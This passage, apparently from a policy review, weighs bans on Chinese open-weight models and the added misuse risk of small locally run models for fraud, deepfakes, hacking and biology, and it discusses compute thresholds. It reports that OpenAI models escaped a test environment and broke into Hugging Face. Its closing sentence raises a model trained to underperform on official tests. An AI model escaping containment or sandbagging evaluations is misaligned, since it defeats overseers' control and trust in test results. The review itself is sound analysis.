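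Supporters of restrictions made economic and security arguments. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development, which the International Center for Law & Economics rejected. Ball also doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. On security, Uren expected that open-weight models would soon be capable of serious hacking and that people would quickly strip out their safeguards. The government can sometimes stop access to a closed model, but nobody can stop access to weights that people have downloaded. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

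Opponents thought a ban would fail for the same reason. Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban might be nearly impossible to enforce. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argued that attackers elsewhere would keep access while American researchers lost it. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

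Opponents could also point to a recent case of defensive use. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safety filters interfered. It then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Uren took this as a reason not to ban such models outright. Tech Policy Press published an argument for a middle position, against bans but in favour of giving open-weight developers the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else.

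The US government has not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. As of mid-October 2026, it had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over the distillation allegations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight models.

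The dispute is mostly about very large models. Amazon's Ergo, which ranks below Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per weight, its file would be roughly 550 GB, over a hundred times the size of the 8-billion-parameter example. Putting a developer on the Entity List could still affect its small models, because the list applies to companies, whatever the size of their models. Listing the developer wouldn't remove the copies already on people's laptops.

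## Do small, locally run models add risk beyond existing tools?

Models that run on laptops can do far more now than in 2024, when the NTIA and Kapoor et al. published their findings. This makes added risk more likely, but a small model can improve a great deal and still offer criminals nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

### How capable small models have become

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given score, using more than 5,000 open language models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests, which covered areas including mathematics, science questions and following instructions. The model size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

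The year probably ended in the first half of 2025, because Puri last consulted the paper's web sources that May. A score of 35% wasn't demanding, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. Puri also warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

A model a tenth the size takes just as much compute to train if its developer uses ten times as many tokens, since training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Puri's trend therefore undermines a size cut-off, such as NTIA's 10 billion parameters, more directly than it undermines a compute threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

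Small models have kept improving since. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 27B equalled GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on a broad index of ability. Qwen3.5 27B runs on a MacBook once quantized, but it knows much less than GPT-5. On a test that measures both factual knowledge and how well a model avoids inventing answers, it scored -42 and GPT-5 scored -10. Artificial Analysis links the gap to size and thinks longer reasoning can't close it.

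By December 2026, the best open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters scored 300 on a newer index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. One of them has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 17.5 GB at 4 bits per weight and fit on a high-end gaming card. On the same index, Raschka gives 337 for the best open-weight model of any size and 368 for the best public closed model. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 256, slightly more than the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which had been one of the two strongest small open models in April.

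Epoch AI measured the gap in months rather than points. In August 2025, it estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the practical lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

### Answering questions and carrying out tasks

High test scores don't guarantee that a model can carry out a job. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. Most tasks required the model to use software tools, for example to search records, check a constraint and submit a decision. The table compares the best open-weight model overall, Gemma 4 26B, with GPT-5.

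| Kind of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| Using one tool | 100% | 98% |
| Using two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing the next step from an earlier result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining several sources | 40% | 42% |
| Planning many steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | 60% | 60% |

The overall tie is partly due to luck in the choice of tasks, since all of GPT-5's failures in the first row came from a single task. The differences in the three middle rows are too uncertain to interpret, with only 45 paired runs in each. The results at the two ends are clearer. Even a 3-billion-parameter model used a single tool correctly in 88% of runs, while no model planned reliably over many steps. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 16% on the hardest tasks, nominally better than GPT-5, but the difference could easily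 be chance.

GPT-5 was nine months old by then, so the study doesn't measure how far small models trail today's best models. It does suggest that small models are better suited to fraud than to breaking into company networks. Writing a tailored message and answering the reply is a short task that a fraudster repeats many times, while a network break-in usually takes a long series of steps that depend on one another. Cost also matters, and Gemma on a Mac completed tasks for about a fifteenth of GPT-5's price.

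### Simulated campaigns on consumer hardware

Puri also estimated the computing power needed to run campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. To keep the scale realistic, Puri started from real past campaigns, broke each into the text, images and audio that a model would have to generate, and measured the computing needed for each piece on a V100, an older data-centre chip. Some quantities were uncertain, such as the length of a cloned voice message, so Puri ran the calculation many times with different values. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

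Most of the estimates fell within the capacity of a single V100 or of Apple's M2 Ultra, a high-end desktop chip. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri found they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

This is good evidence that a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop such a campaign, but it isn't evidence that harm would rise above what existing tools allow. Puri based the disinformation campaign partly on the automated posting around the 2016 Brexit referendum, which amounted to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts. People did that with older software, years before anyone could run a capable language model at home, so a campaign like it belongs in the baseline.

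The simulation covers only generating the material, not other steps such as spreading the propaganda or collecting a victim's money. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough to run the campaigns, but expects that they soon will be. To show added risk, a study would have to find that small models let more people run such campaigns, help the campaigns succeed more often, or make them harder to stop.

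### Sexual images

The evidence of real harm is strongest for AI-generated sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable in 2024, and Casper and colleagues' 2026 finding on child sexual abuse material supports that judgment. Puri cites DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. It used a variant of pix2pix, an image model small enough to run on everyday hardware. Copies still circulate, and Puri writes that they contribute to sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of their victims.

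DeepNude added risk beyond Photoshop because it removed the need for skill. Another small image model may add very little risk beyond the copies of DeepNude that already exist, which is the problem of the rising baseline again. The evidence doesn't allow a more precise estimate, because reports of crimes committed with these tools rarely name the model.

### Persuasion and fraud

Puri cites a 2025 experiment on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. A small model therefore adds no new ability beyond what larger models offer, though it is faster and cheaper than human writers. The experiment measured only the effect of single messages, not the cost of distributing them.

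The evidence on phishing is less direct. Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3.5 could write targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Claude 3.5 is a closed model, so Puri extends the result to small models by noting that several open models under 32 billion parameters have overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters had a rating of 1,382 in 2025, compared with 1,367 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The small model could plausibly write equally good phishing emails, but votes on ordinary conversations don't measure skill at fraud. And if a closed model already writes phishing emails well, a small one adds risk only by being easier to misuse.

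OpenAI has closed accounts that attackers were using, and Puri expects such enforcement to make offline models more attractive. Price is a weaker reason to switch, because closed models have also become cheaper. Puri calculates that GPT-4.1 costs about a fifteenth as much per word generated as GPT-4 did in early 2023. The main advantage of a local model for a fraudster may be that no company is monitoring its use. Puri does not measure how many fraudsters have switched.

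Very small models already make convincing fake faces and voices. StyleGAN2 has fewer than a billion parameters, yet in a 2023 study that Puri cites, people recognised its faces as fake about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. People did about as well in a 2024 study of synthetic speech, which used recordings from a 2021 collection made with lightweight models such as MelGAN. MelGAN has fewer than 10 million parameters, a thousandth of NTIA's cut-off.

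Larger and newer image models fool people somewhat more often. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identified images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, compared with 71% for early versions of Midjourney, a closed image generator. The tests used different images, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a deepfake doesn't need a large model to fool a casual viewer. Neither the face study nor the speech study tested whether a scam would succeed. A person who can't spot a synthetic voice in a recording might still hang up and call the relative who supposedly needed money.

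Figures on actual fraud don't show whether small, local models add risk either. Puri cites a 1,265% rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023, and a survey in which 25% of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Both come from companies that sell security products, and neither separates small models from large ones. The phishing figure also covers the months when ChatGPT, a closed service, first became popular.

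### Hacking

Puri's simulation includes phishing but not breaking into a computer system, so it provides little evidence about how useful small models are for hacking. Neither the published lag estimates for cybersecurity nor Wallace and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss provide the missing evidence, because they concern larger models.

The remaining evidence is indirect and conflicting. Gemma 4 26B failed completely on long plans in Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, which suggests that a small model would struggle to carry out an intrusion by itself. But Artificial Analysis found that the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B beat GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, 36% to 27%, on difficult command-line tasks that require some of the same skills as hacking. These tasks were legitimate and no defender was trying to stop the model, so the result doesn't show that a small model could break into a protected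 network.

A small model might also help a hacker who does the planning. The relevant baseline would then be the same hacker with free tools such as Metasploit. Kapoor and colleagues included such tools in their baseline in 2024, when they judged the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection to be low. Puri cites no experiment that makes this comparison with a small model.

### Biological weapons

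The direct way to measure added biological risk is to give two groups the same task, one with web search and the other with web search plus a model, and compare their results. Puri cites no such trial with a small model. Puri argues that someone could cause a catastrophe with very little computing power by using AI to design a pathogen, but notes that the person would still need a laboratory to make it.

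In July 2024, NTIA stated that existing models gave no more help than the internet, but small models have since overtaken the models it described. Epoch AI lists scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The best closed model it lists from before that date scored 54%. A year later, an open model with about 30 billion parameters scored 71%. This is a reason to repeat the comparison with web search, but it doesn't prove that the answer has changed, because answering exam questions is very different from working with dangerous organisms.

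Small language models also store fewer facts and produce more made-up answers than large ones, and a novice may not notice the mistakes. A web page written by an expert could be a better guide. Connecting the model to a search engine would reduce the problem, but then some of the help would come from a tool people already have. None of this applies to specialised biological design tools, which NTIA exempted from its size cut-off.

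### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds doubt that training compute tracks danger closely enough. In the summary given by Ansari, Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship is unstable, that risk doesn't always rise with compute, and that thresholds ignore what users do with a model after training. Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a threshold:

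- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more computing power each time the model answers

The last method needs no extra training. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A laptop can make the attempts overnight. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. Repetition works poorly when the user can't check the answer or the model lacks the necessary facts.

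Distillation raises the same difficulty as the four methods, because the EU's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent model. The EU and California count fine-tuning, but it usually takes too little compute to bring a small model near the threshold.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter, meant to spare small developers, and that new dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. Pistillo, working with other colleagues, has also defended thresholds as practical if regulators add capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari likewise considers thresholds necessary but insufficient.

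The capability figures support the defenders' argument about new abilities. The best small models are still well behind the frontier, so regulators who test the largest models can learn about a new danger before it appears in models that run on a gaming card. If Epoch AI's 2025 estimate still holds, the lag is 6 to 12 months. The argument is much weaker for harms that never depended on frontier models, such as fake nudes made with DeepNude and synthetic voices made with MelGAN. A filter for large models would not have caught either tool.

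Limits low enough to stop the simulated campaigns would also disrupt ordinary business and research. Puri measured the computing needed for five everyday jobs, including predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training a product recommendation system, and each took more than any of the campaigns. The computing power used in one biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of synthetic images, words or word fragments.

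That finding applies most directly to export controls and other limits on access to chips. A lower training threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP, would place duties on developers without stopping a hospital from using its computers. But it would apply to many more developers and still not cover models as small as MelGAN.

Puri also considers the objection that limits on computing power at least keep harmful campaigns small. Puri accepts this for threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and drone swarms, but argues that other campaigns can do serious damage without being large, and that a single pathogen could be catastrophic. The Brexit example supports this argument only if the automated posts influenced the vote, which Puri presents as a common belief and doesn't try to prove.

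Puri instead suggests testing models of any size directly for harmful abilities and reviewing those that raise concern more closely. This would address the critics' main complaint, but it would require a skilled and well-funded regulator, and the tests would quickly go out of date. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping its harmful abilities.
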